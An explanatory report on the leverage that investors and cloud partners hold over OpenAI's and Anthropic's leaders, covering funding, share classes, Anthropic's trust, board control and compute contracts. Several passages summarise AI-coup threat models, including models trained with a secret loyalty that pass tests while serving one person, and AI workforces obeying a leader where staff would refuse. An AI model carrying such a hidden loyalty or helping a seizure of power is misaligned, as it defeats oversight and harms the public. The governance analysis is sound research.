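# Investor and Cloud-Partner Leverage over the Leaders of Frontier AI Companies

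## The labs, their backers and what restraint would mean

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Some labs are part of much larger firms, such as Google and Meta, which pay for their AI research largely out of other businesses and run it in their own data centres. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have no such parent company and have grown by raising money and renting computers from outsiders. A lab's backers are the parties that supply it with capital, computing power or both. A backer that rents computing capacity to a lab is a cloud partner, and often owns shares in the lab as well. This arrangement raises the political question of whether backers could stop the head of a lab who tried to turn a lead in AI into lasting power over everyone else, and whether they would want to.

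### Why the labs need outside money and machines

To train a large model, a lab runs many thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. Each answer from the finished model takes more chip time, which engineers call inference, so the total rises with every new customer. Both kinds of work need data centres so large that the industry measures them in gigawatts of electric power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. A lab that wanted to build its own data centres would need land, a grid connection, chips and several years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had data centres because they were renting out computers long before the current models existed.

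*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the ties among about 9,700 organisations. The researchers extracted these ties from more than 13,000 public documents, starting from 36 model providers. Chip designers and manufacturers such as NVIDIA and TSMC are furthest upstream, followed by cloud providers, and model developers depend on both. They argue that dependence on scarce inputs creates power, so a map of who relies on whom shows where power lies. They also point out loops, in which money or goods return to where they started and no organisation is simply upstream of another. One such loop forms when a chip company invests in a lab that then buys its chips. Because public documents leave out private deals, the map is better evidence that a tie exists than of how strong it is.

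The labs have promised their suppliers far more than they currently earn. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895.4 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI has more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments and $50 billion of annualised revenue, also about thirteen years' worth. These ratios overstate the strain on both companies, because the contracts run for many years and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Still, a company can sign contracts this large only if a wealthy backer shares its expectations of growth.

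Backers also supply customers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists the company's needs as compute, distribution and capital. Anthropic relies heavily on its cloud partners for distribution. They sell access to Claude to their own clients and keep a fee. These sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to roughly 44% between January and September 2026, according to prospectus figures reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

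### Who the backers are

In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from NVIDIA and the Japanese group SoftBank. The deal valued the company at $730 billion before the new money. By March the round had grown to $122 billion. In November investors wired another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more expected, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Deutscher.

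Anthropic instead sold shares to the public. According to Anthropic (2026), its initial public offering closed on 20 November at $83 a share and brought in about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven of its suppliers and partners (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of TSMC) bought a further $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Google and NVIDIA bought $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

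The ownership percentages are more reliable for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from the final prospectus, as Lichtenberg reports it. OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, and its figures are rough estimates that Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, worked out in March from past rounds and company disclosures. SoftBank's is the firmest of these because SoftBank publishes its own holding. The November money should have changed them little, because even $20 billion of new shares at $1.25 trillion would shrink each earlier stake by less than 2%. The details of Microsoft's computing contracts with both labs, and of Amazon's with OpenAI, come from the companies' announcements.

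**Main backers of OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 (earlier dates stand in the cells)**

| Lab | Backer | Stake | Money invested or committed | Compute sold to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | about 23% (estimate, March 2026) | about $13bn committed by late 2025, before later rounds | $250bn of cloud services (October 2025) |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | about 13% (March 2026) | $64.6bn, including all of its February 2026 pledge | mainly a financial backer |
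| OpenAI | Amazon | about 6%, counting the full $50bn (estimate, March 2026) | $50bn, of which $35bn was at first conditional | $38bn (November 2025), enlarged by $100bn (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | NVIDIA | about 4% (estimate, March 2026) | $30bn in the February 2026 round | 3 GW of systems for inference and 2 GW for training |
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | about $18bn | at least $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 |
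| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | about $33bn | at least $121.3bn, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Anthropic | NVIDIA | about 2.6% (estimate, March 2026) | $10bn committed in late 2025, $10bn at the public offering | chips, largely inside rented capacity |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | about 1.3% (estimate, March 2026) | $5bn committed in late 2025, plus part of the $26bn share sale | $30bn of cloud capacity (November 2025) |

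The number of gigawatts in NVIDIA's row for OpenAI comes from Converge Digest, and the late-2025 pledges to Anthropic come from Fortune (2026). Amazon holds loans that convert into Anthropic stock, and full conversion would raise its share of the company to 23.6%. The table omits several smaller suppliers and investors. For example, a May release on the website of GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, mentions graphics chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

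Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA hold stakes in both labs. Owning stakes in several competing labs, known as cross-holding, reduces a backer's losses if one lab fails. The cloud partners also build their own models. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

### The worry about lab executives

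Lab leaders themselves have voiced fears about concentrated power, usually with a rival in mind. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) summarises an August 2026 interview in which OpenAI's chief executive said he worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. Altman thought the fear of losing control of AI could bring this about, because frightened people might give up liberty for safety. Wheatley took the remark as a dig at Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

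*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes in detail how AI could help someone seize a state. Anyone attempting this has long needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse, leak or resign. The paper argues that AI systems that outperform human experts at strategy, cyber attack and weapons design could do the work in their place. It names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to try.

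They see three openings for the head of a lab. The first is singular loyalty, in which a workforce of AI systems follows the leader's orders even where human staff might have refused. The second is secret loyalty. A leader, or a few engineers, could train a model to serve them covertly while behaving normally in tests, then supply it to customers that include the armed forces. The third is exclusive access, in which the lab keeps its strongest model to itself and a small circle uses it to plan, hack or design weapons. The advantage could grow quickly if the model also speeds up research on its successor. Using a model this way is close to ordinary business strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock market filing as making such self-improvement the core of its business plan, on the ground that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

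Davidson and colleagues analyse how a coup could happen and offer no evidence that any executive intends one. They recommend that AI developers forbid their models to help with a coup, check them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent parties access to powerful capabilities. Governments should require these steps and strengthen their own oversight. A board of directors has a place in this scheme because it is part of the developer, but investors and cloud partners have no comparable task. The paper's reasoning still gives them some importance, because an executive who has replaced reluctant staff with AI needs chips and electricity, and other companies own most of the machines that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

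### Restraining a business and restraining a bid for dominance

A bid for dominance is an attempt by a lab's leaders to use AI to gain power that competitors, courts or governments can no longer check. Market dominance means that competitors can no longer check the company, and political dominance means that courts and governments also can't check its leaders. A backer restrains such a bid if its actions or threats cause the leaders to drop, delay or change the plan. Selling shares in protest counts only if it has that effect.

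Contracts, votes and alternatives determine whether backers can restrain an executive, but whether they would do so depends on what they know and what they stand to gain. Even backers with ample power to act may have good reason not to. If a lab has defeated its competitors, its shareholders own part of a monopoly. Their shares are much less attractive if the lab's leader has escaped the law, because no court can then enforce their claims.

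Backers routinely influence how fast a lab spends, what it charges and whose chips it buys, but this is little evidence that they could restrain an executive's bid for dominance. In a dispute over prices, both sides expect to keep trading under the same laws, and the executive weighs one sum of money against another. An executive bidding for dominance may accept a ruinous loss this year because victory would make the loss irrelevant. Backers may also fail to notice the bid, since a quarterly report will show that a lab has overspent but not that a model has a secret loyalty.

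Neither lab is obliged simply to obey its backers. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the directors. The foundation and the trust are the labs' own check on their executives, while backers are outside this structure and have to rely on leverage.

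### Leverage as dependence

Leverage is the ability to change what a lab's leaders do by threatening a loss they cannot cheaply avoid. The idea goes back to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that power belongs to a relationship and never to one party alone. In Emerson's account the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

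B's dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and it falls as B finds the same thing elsewhere.

Suppose a lab runs on 6 gigawatts of computing, and each gigawatt earns it $10 billion a year after all costs. One supplier provides all of it, and no other supplier will have spare capacity for a year. If that supplier cut the lab off, the lab would lose $60 billion, so it does better to accept any demand that costs less. Now suppose three suppliers provide 2 gigawatts each, and each has half a gigawatt to spare. If one withdraws, the other two can replace 1 gigawatt immediately for an extra $2 billion. The lab also loses $10 billion on the gigawatt it can't replace, so the withdrawal costs it $12 billion in total. Each supplier's leverage has fallen by four-fifths. Splitting the business three ways would have reduced it by two-thirds, and the other two suppliers' spare capacity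 accounts for the rest.

Suppliers also depend on the lab. If rent is $5 billion a gigawatt and a supplier can find new tenants for half of the capacity it takes back, a sole supplier loses $15 billion in rent to inflict a $60 billion loss on the lab. One supplier among three loses $5 billion to inflict $12 billion, which is a worse trade, and if it owns shares in the lab it also bears part of the lab's loss. Emerson also described how the weaker side can regain power by forming a coalition. If all three suppliers withdraw together, the lab's loss is $60 billion again.

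The labs have looked for alternatives, as Emerson would have expected of a dependent party. The May release on GIC's site lists new Anthropic agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from Google and Broadcom, in addition to the chips from SpaceX. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon and Google come to $231.3 billion, about a quarter of the total that Rijo gives. Having several suppliers may protect Anthropic less than the number suggests, because Google, Amazon and NVIDIA all design chips that TSMC manufactures, and an interruption there would affect all three.

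Investors and cloud partners have unequal leverage over the labs. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. The November share sales added about $118 billion before costs. With that much cash, Anthropic could withstand a threat to withhold the next investment for some time, even though it still has contracts to pay. OpenAI looks more exposed to such a threat because it has heavy infrastructure bills to pay before it lists its shares, which it plans to do in 2027. Even with enough cash, both labs would still depend on others for computing power, since nobody can buy several gigawatts of working data centre capacity at short notice. An executive seeking dominance would probably care less than before about next year's share price and more about keeping the chips running. By Emerson's reasoning, investors would then lose power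 over that executive while cloud partners gained it.

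## Shares, votes and board seats

Shareholders normally control a chief executive through the board of directors. They elect the directors, usually with one vote for each share, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders also vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, which sets out the rights of each class of stock, but they can't give the chief executive orders. An investor who wants to stop an executive therefore needs enough votes to replace directors or enough influence over the current ones.

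A company can weaken investors' control by selling shares that carry economic rights (a claim on profits) but few or no voting rights, or by letting someone other than its investors choose the directors. Meta and SpaceX have concentrated votes in one person, and OpenAI has given a nonprofit the power to choose directors. Anthropic has combined the two methods and is the best documented case because of its stock market filings.

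### How Anthropic's investors lost their director

Until the public offering, Anthropic's venture investors had their own director. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elected four of the seven directors, and common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture funds usually buy, elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. If Razavi did not approve certain issues of new stock, the charter protected some existing holders against dilution. An earlier charter had gone further by requiring the consent of either 61% of the directors or the preferred holders' director for some decisions, which were listed in a confidential agreement.

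By August 2026 Anthropic was preparing to give its co-founders extra votes for the first time, to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In September it was asking shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. They evidently did, since the plan took effect with the offering. The new structure has no board seat for preferred shareholders. The trust still chooses four directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three.

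Investors had reasons to agree, since the listing let them sell their shares and founder control has not kept buyers away from technology stocks. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the difference, because the companies investors most want to own are also best able to insist on it.

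### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Under the charter, the trust alone elects and removes a majority of the directors. Stockholders as a whole elect the remaining directors and decide all other matters put to them, in what can be called the general vote.

**Anthropic's classes of common stock after the November 2026 offering**

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
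| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners, Anthropic's charitable fund | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
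| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects four of seven directors |

The public can buy only Class A stock, and Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post by a regular user of Claude, concludes that Anthropic has deliberately removed shareholder oversight and left only governments to watch the company. The post is accurate about investors but goes too far overall, because the trust can still replace most of the board.

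The founders' single Class F share carries however many votes make up 50.1% of the total. If investors hold 8 billion Class A shares, it carries about 8.03 billion votes (8 × 50.1 ÷ 49.9). If Anthropic then sells another 2 billion Class A shares, the figure rises to about 10.04 billion. New stock therefore never dilutes the founders' majority (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The founders could give away nearly all their other shares and still keep that majority.

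Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can decide how to cast the Class F votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of three other members to win a general vote with the Class F votes. He also has some votes that he doesn't share with the other founders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts Anthropic filed include irrevocable proxies from two charities, which let him vote their Anthropic stock.

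If neither side has a majority of the founders, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 70% to 30% against. Class F then also divides 70 to 30, and the proposal fails by that margin. Class A holders, who include the founders themselves, would therefore decide the outcome when the founders split, and Amazon and Google would still have no say.

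A founder leaves the company's voting vehicle by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report. Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders or their successors remaining. This might take decades. Class A holders would then control the general vote, but the board would divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders could replace only some of the directors each year. Companies once used such staggered boards to discourage hostile takeovers.

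Class E matters less in ordinary business. Employees receive no dividends on it and lose it if they join a competitor. It carries votes only on specified protections, but one of these concerns the trust.

### The trust's four directors

The trust elects directors but has no authority over strategy or daily management. Four of its five trustee seats were filled at the time of the offering. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees choose their colleagues and successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). They must first notify the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee,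 and is allowed to because the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule requiring independent members.

The trust gained the right to four seats in February 2026. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted that its appointees became a majority only on 14 April, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board. A majority of directors can dismiss a chief executive, so the trust has a formal power that Amazon and Google lack. Under the charter that loops examined, the trust also received advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A trustee worried about an executive's bid for dominance would want this warning, but training a secret loyalty into a model that the company keeps would not trigger it.

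The trust's majority is narrow. Zinner reports that one of its four seats needs approval beyond the trust's own choice. If that approval did not come, the trust and the founders' side would have three directors each. Under the pre-offering charter, a chief executive who was a director and had no conflict of interest broke tied votes. A vote on Amodei's dismissal would presumably count as a conflict, but a vote on how fast to train the next model might not. If the listed company kept this rule, an empty seat would give the chief executive the deciding vote on most business. Such a vacancy is realistic, because one of the trust's seats was still empty in early October after a resignation in May.

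### What Amazon and Google could do with votes

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, all in Class N shares that they can't simply exchange for Class A. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) specifies that these shares generally become voting stock only when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore can't vote its Class N shares, though it can give a buyer votes by selling them.

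Suppose both companies sold everything and the buyers agreed to vote together. They would own 28.0% of Anthropic. The other Class N stock would remain without votes. Anthropic's charitable fund holds 6.5% of the company, and the suppliers other than Google bought about another 1.5% in November. Class A would then make up at most 92% of all stock, and the buyers' part of the general vote would be about

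49.9% × 28.0 ÷ 92 = 15.2%

The figure rises slightly if some suppliers hold more Class N from earlier rounds, but this hardly matters because Class A as a whole never has more than 49.9% of the votes. Even if every other Class A holder joined the buyers, including founders voting their personal shares, Class F would outvote them 50.1 to 49.9. Converting Amazon's remaining loans into stock would only redistribute votes within the 49.9%.

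In practice the founders' margin is much wider. They each own about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic's fund owns 846.8 million shares, and if that is 6.5% of the stock, the company has about 13 billion shares outstanding. Roughly 8 billion of those are Class A, so the founders also hold about a fifth of that class. If they vote together, they can cast around 60% of the general vote.

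The buyers would be stronger after Class F expired, with about 30% of the general vote, perhaps enough to win a poorly attended election. But that vote fills only three of the seven seats, and the trust's share has no expiry date.

The only vote the law gives Class N is on charter amendments that would harm the rights of that class in particular. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, gives the holders of every class this separate vote. Amazon and Google own most of Class N, so together they could probably block an attempt to strip their shares of value. The vote protects their investment but doesn't let them remove a director or object to what Anthropic does with a model.

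### The ownership caps

Rijo lists a 12% cap on Amazon's stake among the contract terms, which seems to conflict with Amazon's 14.6% stake. The two percentages are most likely based on different share counts. The prospectus measures Amazon's stake against the shares that exist today. Financing contracts often use a fully diluted count, which adds the shares a company has promised through stock options, employee awards and convertible loans.

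Amazon holds 14.6% of 13 billion shares, or about 1.9 billion. Vonk cites a press valuation of about $1.5 trillion at the offering price of $83, which implies about 18 billion shares on the fuller count. Amazon's stake would be 10.5% of those, well below the cap. A cap on shares would also explain why Amazon has kept part of its claim as loans. This is an inference from share counts, and the cap may instead have applied only while Anthropic was private.

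The other reported cap, 14.99%, closely matches the terms that The New York Times found in legal filings in March 2025, under which Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic and had no votes, board seat or observer. Google's 13.4% is below that limit on either count. Neither cap affects the general vote, since the shares would carry no votes however large the stake. The 15% level is significant in British merger law, which helps explain why a buyer might want to stay just under it.

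### Who can overrule the trust

Trustees who choose their own successors might abuse their position or make bad decisions, with nobody else able to correct them. Anthropic therefore gave the trust what it called failsafe provisions when it announced the trust in 2023. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-authors make the case for such an override in a paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Fried and his co-authors warn that such guardians may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they were meant to achieve, a danger they call the "Ben & Jerry's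 risk". Investors have a remedy if they can end the arrangement by supermajority.

AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, saw the same provision as a weakness. Anthropic had published neither the trust's full terms nor the size of the supermajority, so the site argued that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Whether the override is a safeguard depends largely on who can use it. Fried worries about guardians who answer to nobody, while AI Lab Watch worries about guardians who can act only when investors don't object.

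In Anthropic's pre-offering charter, loops found no provision for overriding the trust. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. Any power to act against the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic filed that agreement with its October 2026 registration statement, along with an agreement governing the founders' company. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

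The founders' majority moves the power to override the trust from investors in general to people inside the company. Amazon, Google and the venture funds lose their last formal route to the board. Critics had worried that commercial investors might gather a supermajority, dissolve the trust and install managers who cared only about profit. Investors can no longer do this against the founders' wishes, which makes the trust safer in that respect.

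It also makes the trust less able to restrain the founders. Suppose the trustees learn that the chief executive is using an unreleased model to escape the control of the courts. Their four directors could dismiss the executive, but if at least four founders objected and the employees backed them, they could overrule the trust and reinstate their colleague.

Employees might well refuse to help someone whom the trustees had credibly accused of a crime. But they might also trust a familiar leader over four outsiders, as most of OpenAI's staff did when its board dismissed Altman in 2023. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) uses that episode to ask who can refuse an AI company's leaders. At Anthropic, the trust formally has that power, though the founders and staff can overrule it together. The founders' need for staff support limits their power while the company has many employees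 who are hard to replace. That limit would weaken if AI systems took over much of the work.

### OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's whole board and can replace directors at any time, as OpenAI explained when it restructured in October 2025. Special voting rights give the Foundation this power regardless of how much stock it owns. It held about 26% after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft. Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and NVIDIA now own an estimated 46% together, but none of them appoints a director.

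The charter determines whether these shareholders could at least remove directors. Under Delaware's default rule, only the class of stock that elects a director can remove that director without cause. By that rule, only the Foundation has this power. A charter can also give other shareholders a removal right, but OpenAI mentions none in its public account of the structure. Even if investors had that right, the Foundation would fill any seat they emptied.

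The Foundation is less separate from management than Anthropic's trust is. At the restructuring, its board and the company's board had almost the same members, and Altman sat on both. To replace the company's directors, most of the Foundation's directors would have had to replace themselves. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the Foundation as a charity and can intervene, which no investor can do. Fried argues that the restructuring did not solve OpenAI's underlying problem.

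SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Meta have simpler arrangements. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg hold stock with ten votes a share, while the public's shares have one. Regulatory filings from before SpaceX's 2026 listing gave Musk a little over 40% of the equity and nearly 80% of the votes. Power remained concentrated with Musk after the listing, according to the Reuters report on Ya Libnan. Zuckerberg has about 13% of Meta's equity and around 61% of its votes. Each man can elect the entire board alone, so he can replace any director who tries to restrain him.

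Meta's history suggests that other investors can then do little. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at the company's annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, but because of legal pressure rather than shareholder proposals. Meta also earns enough from advertising to pay for much of its AI work, so its investors have less power than OpenAI's to influence the company by withholding money.

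The companies differ in how many people a leader must win over. Musk and Zuckerberg need nobody else's vote. Amodei needs the support of three other founders in the general vote, and would also have to win over the employees if the trust objected. Altman needs to keep the confidence of OpenAI's directors, most of whom sit on both of its boards. In all four companies, the largest outside investors could lose a vote against the leader even if they all voted together.

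### Why cloud partners accept weak rights

Competition law is one reason companies that have invested tens of billions of dollars accept so little formal say. Because the cloud partners compete with the labs, regulators may treat taking control of a lab as a merger between competitors. In the United States, a company generally has to notify regulators before it buys a large block of voting stock, but non-voting stock requires no such notice. The law also restricts anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, so an Amazon executive on Anthropic's board would be likely to draw a challenge.

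The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, a lower bar than control. Under the CMA's guidance, a company with more than 25% of the votes normally has material influence. The CMA may examine any holding of 15% or more, and in exceptional cases a smaller one. It also considers board representation and commercial ties, including dependence on a supplier. A cloud company that already provides much of a lab's computing therefore has good reason to limit its votes and board rights.

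The CMA applied this test to the main partnerships. In September 2024 it ended its review of Amazon's investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small to fall under the CMA's powers. In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had never gained control, so there was no new merger to review.

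The CMA recognised that a backer can affect a lab's commercial decisions without a voting board seat, since Microsoft had never held one at OpenAI. But commercial policy covers matters such as products, prices and suppliers, and the CMA did not consider whether Microsoft could stop an executive who was willing to lose money or break the law.

For a few months Microsoft had an observer who could attend OpenAI's board meetings and read the board's papers but not vote. It got the seat after Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, about which it had received almost no warning. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States were examining the partnership. Microsoft said OpenAI's new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer necessary. The timing suggests it also wanted to reduce its legal exposure. OpenAI then replaced observers with regular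 meetings for its main partners and investors.

A board observer could be more useful against a bid for dominance than a small block of votes, because directors would see the evidence before shareholders did. Executives can also withhold information from the board, but by giving up its observer seat, Microsoft lost a chance to hear directors' concerns before they acted.

Cloud partners have other ways to learn about a lab's business. In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They had used compulsory orders to obtain documents from Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff found that the deals gave cloud companies rights to share in revenue, access to technical and business information that others could not get, and in some cases consultation or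 control rights. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff worried that these terms could tie labs to their partners and make it harder for other developers to obtain chips and engineers, but they did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

These terms suggest that cloud companies mainly want access. Amazon and Google can collect rent from Anthropic and fees on their sales of Claude without a seat on its board. A cloud company that controlled Anthropic would also have to include Anthropic's losses in its own accounts, would take more of the blame for Anthropic's models, and might drive away the researchers who left OpenAI to found an independent lab.

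Access is therefore a poor substitute for control when a backer wants to restrain an executive. Contracts can entitle the backer to information, payment and sometimes consultation, but they don't let it choose who runs the lab. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent that their shares don't give them. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

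## Compute contracts

Amazon owns many of the machines that run Claude and could switch them off within hours, though it can't vote Dario Amodei out of Anthropic. The two companies' long-term supply contracts, which they wrote to protect a sale, determine whether Amazon has the right to do this and what it would lose. Any supplier that wanted to restrain a lab's leader would have to use the terms of its contract or breach them.

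### What each side has promised

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay agreements, which oblige the customer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has promised Google and Amazon $231.3 billion and must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The minimum owed to Google rose from about $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion in November. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, known as a true-up.

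According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy the breach. It cannot end an agreement just because it needs fewer chips than it expected. It can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft agreement that cover capacity Microsoft never delivered.

The suppliers' rights to stop providing compute are harder to establish. The 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October filing, as listed by Rijo, include financing agreements, a chip lease and two office leases, but no cloud hosting contract. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file. Investors therefore don't know when Amazon can suspend service to Anthropic, although they do know when Anthropic can leave Amazon.

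The cloud companies' published terms for ordinary customers are the best available guide to their powers over AI companies. Amazon's standard agreement allows it to suspend a customer immediately, on notice, for a breach or for use that creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. The customer still owes any fees that build up during the suspension. Google's standard terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a violation of its use policy before Google may suspend service, though Google can act faster in an emergency. A customer as large as Anthropic has almost certainly negotiated its own version, probably with narrower grounds and longer notice, so the suppliers' powers over it are likely to be weaker.

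General contract law fills some of the gap. If one side commits a serious breach, the other can usually stop performing and claim damages. A supplier that stops when the customer has not seriously breached the contract commits a serious breach itself. If Amazon cut Anthropic off and a court later found that Amazon had no grounds to do so, Anthropic could leave the agreement and would no longer owe the rest of its $110 billion minimum.

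### Four ways to withhold computing power

A supplier could begin by refusing new orders. It has no duty to sell more than it has promised, so it can refuse without breaching the contract or giving a reason. It also loses little revenue while other customers are waiting for chips. The refusal affects the lab only when the lab outgrows its existing capacity, which may take months or years.

Anthropic ran short of compute in early 2026. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter, while it had planned for 10 times. Anthropic had to impose usage limits that frustrated customers, but it kept growing and soon found another supplier. One supplier's refusal to provide compute would have worked only if the others had also refused.

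Slow delivery takes effect sooner, on the date the lab expected its new machines, and is easy to disguise because data centres often open late. Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from others were arriving behind schedule. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). However, a disguised delay is a poor way to restrain executives, because they have no reason to change course if they put it down to bad luck, and the supplier can't explain its real motive without admitting to a breach.

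A late supplier also goes unpaid for what it hasn't delivered, and may lose the order. When Google rented chips from SpaceX, the contract allowed it to leave, or take fewer chips at a lower fee, if SpaceX missed the deadline of 30 September 2026 by more than a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

Suspension for breaking the use rules is the fastest step, because the supplier can carry it out in hours, but breaches can be hard to find. An executive who used rented machines to hack a government network would plainly violate any cloud company's rules. But training a model to be secretly loyal to one person looks like any other training from outside, and cloud companies ordinarily promise not to inspect what their customers run. A supplier that acted on suspicion would risk the whole contract and might interrupt its own clients' access to Claude.

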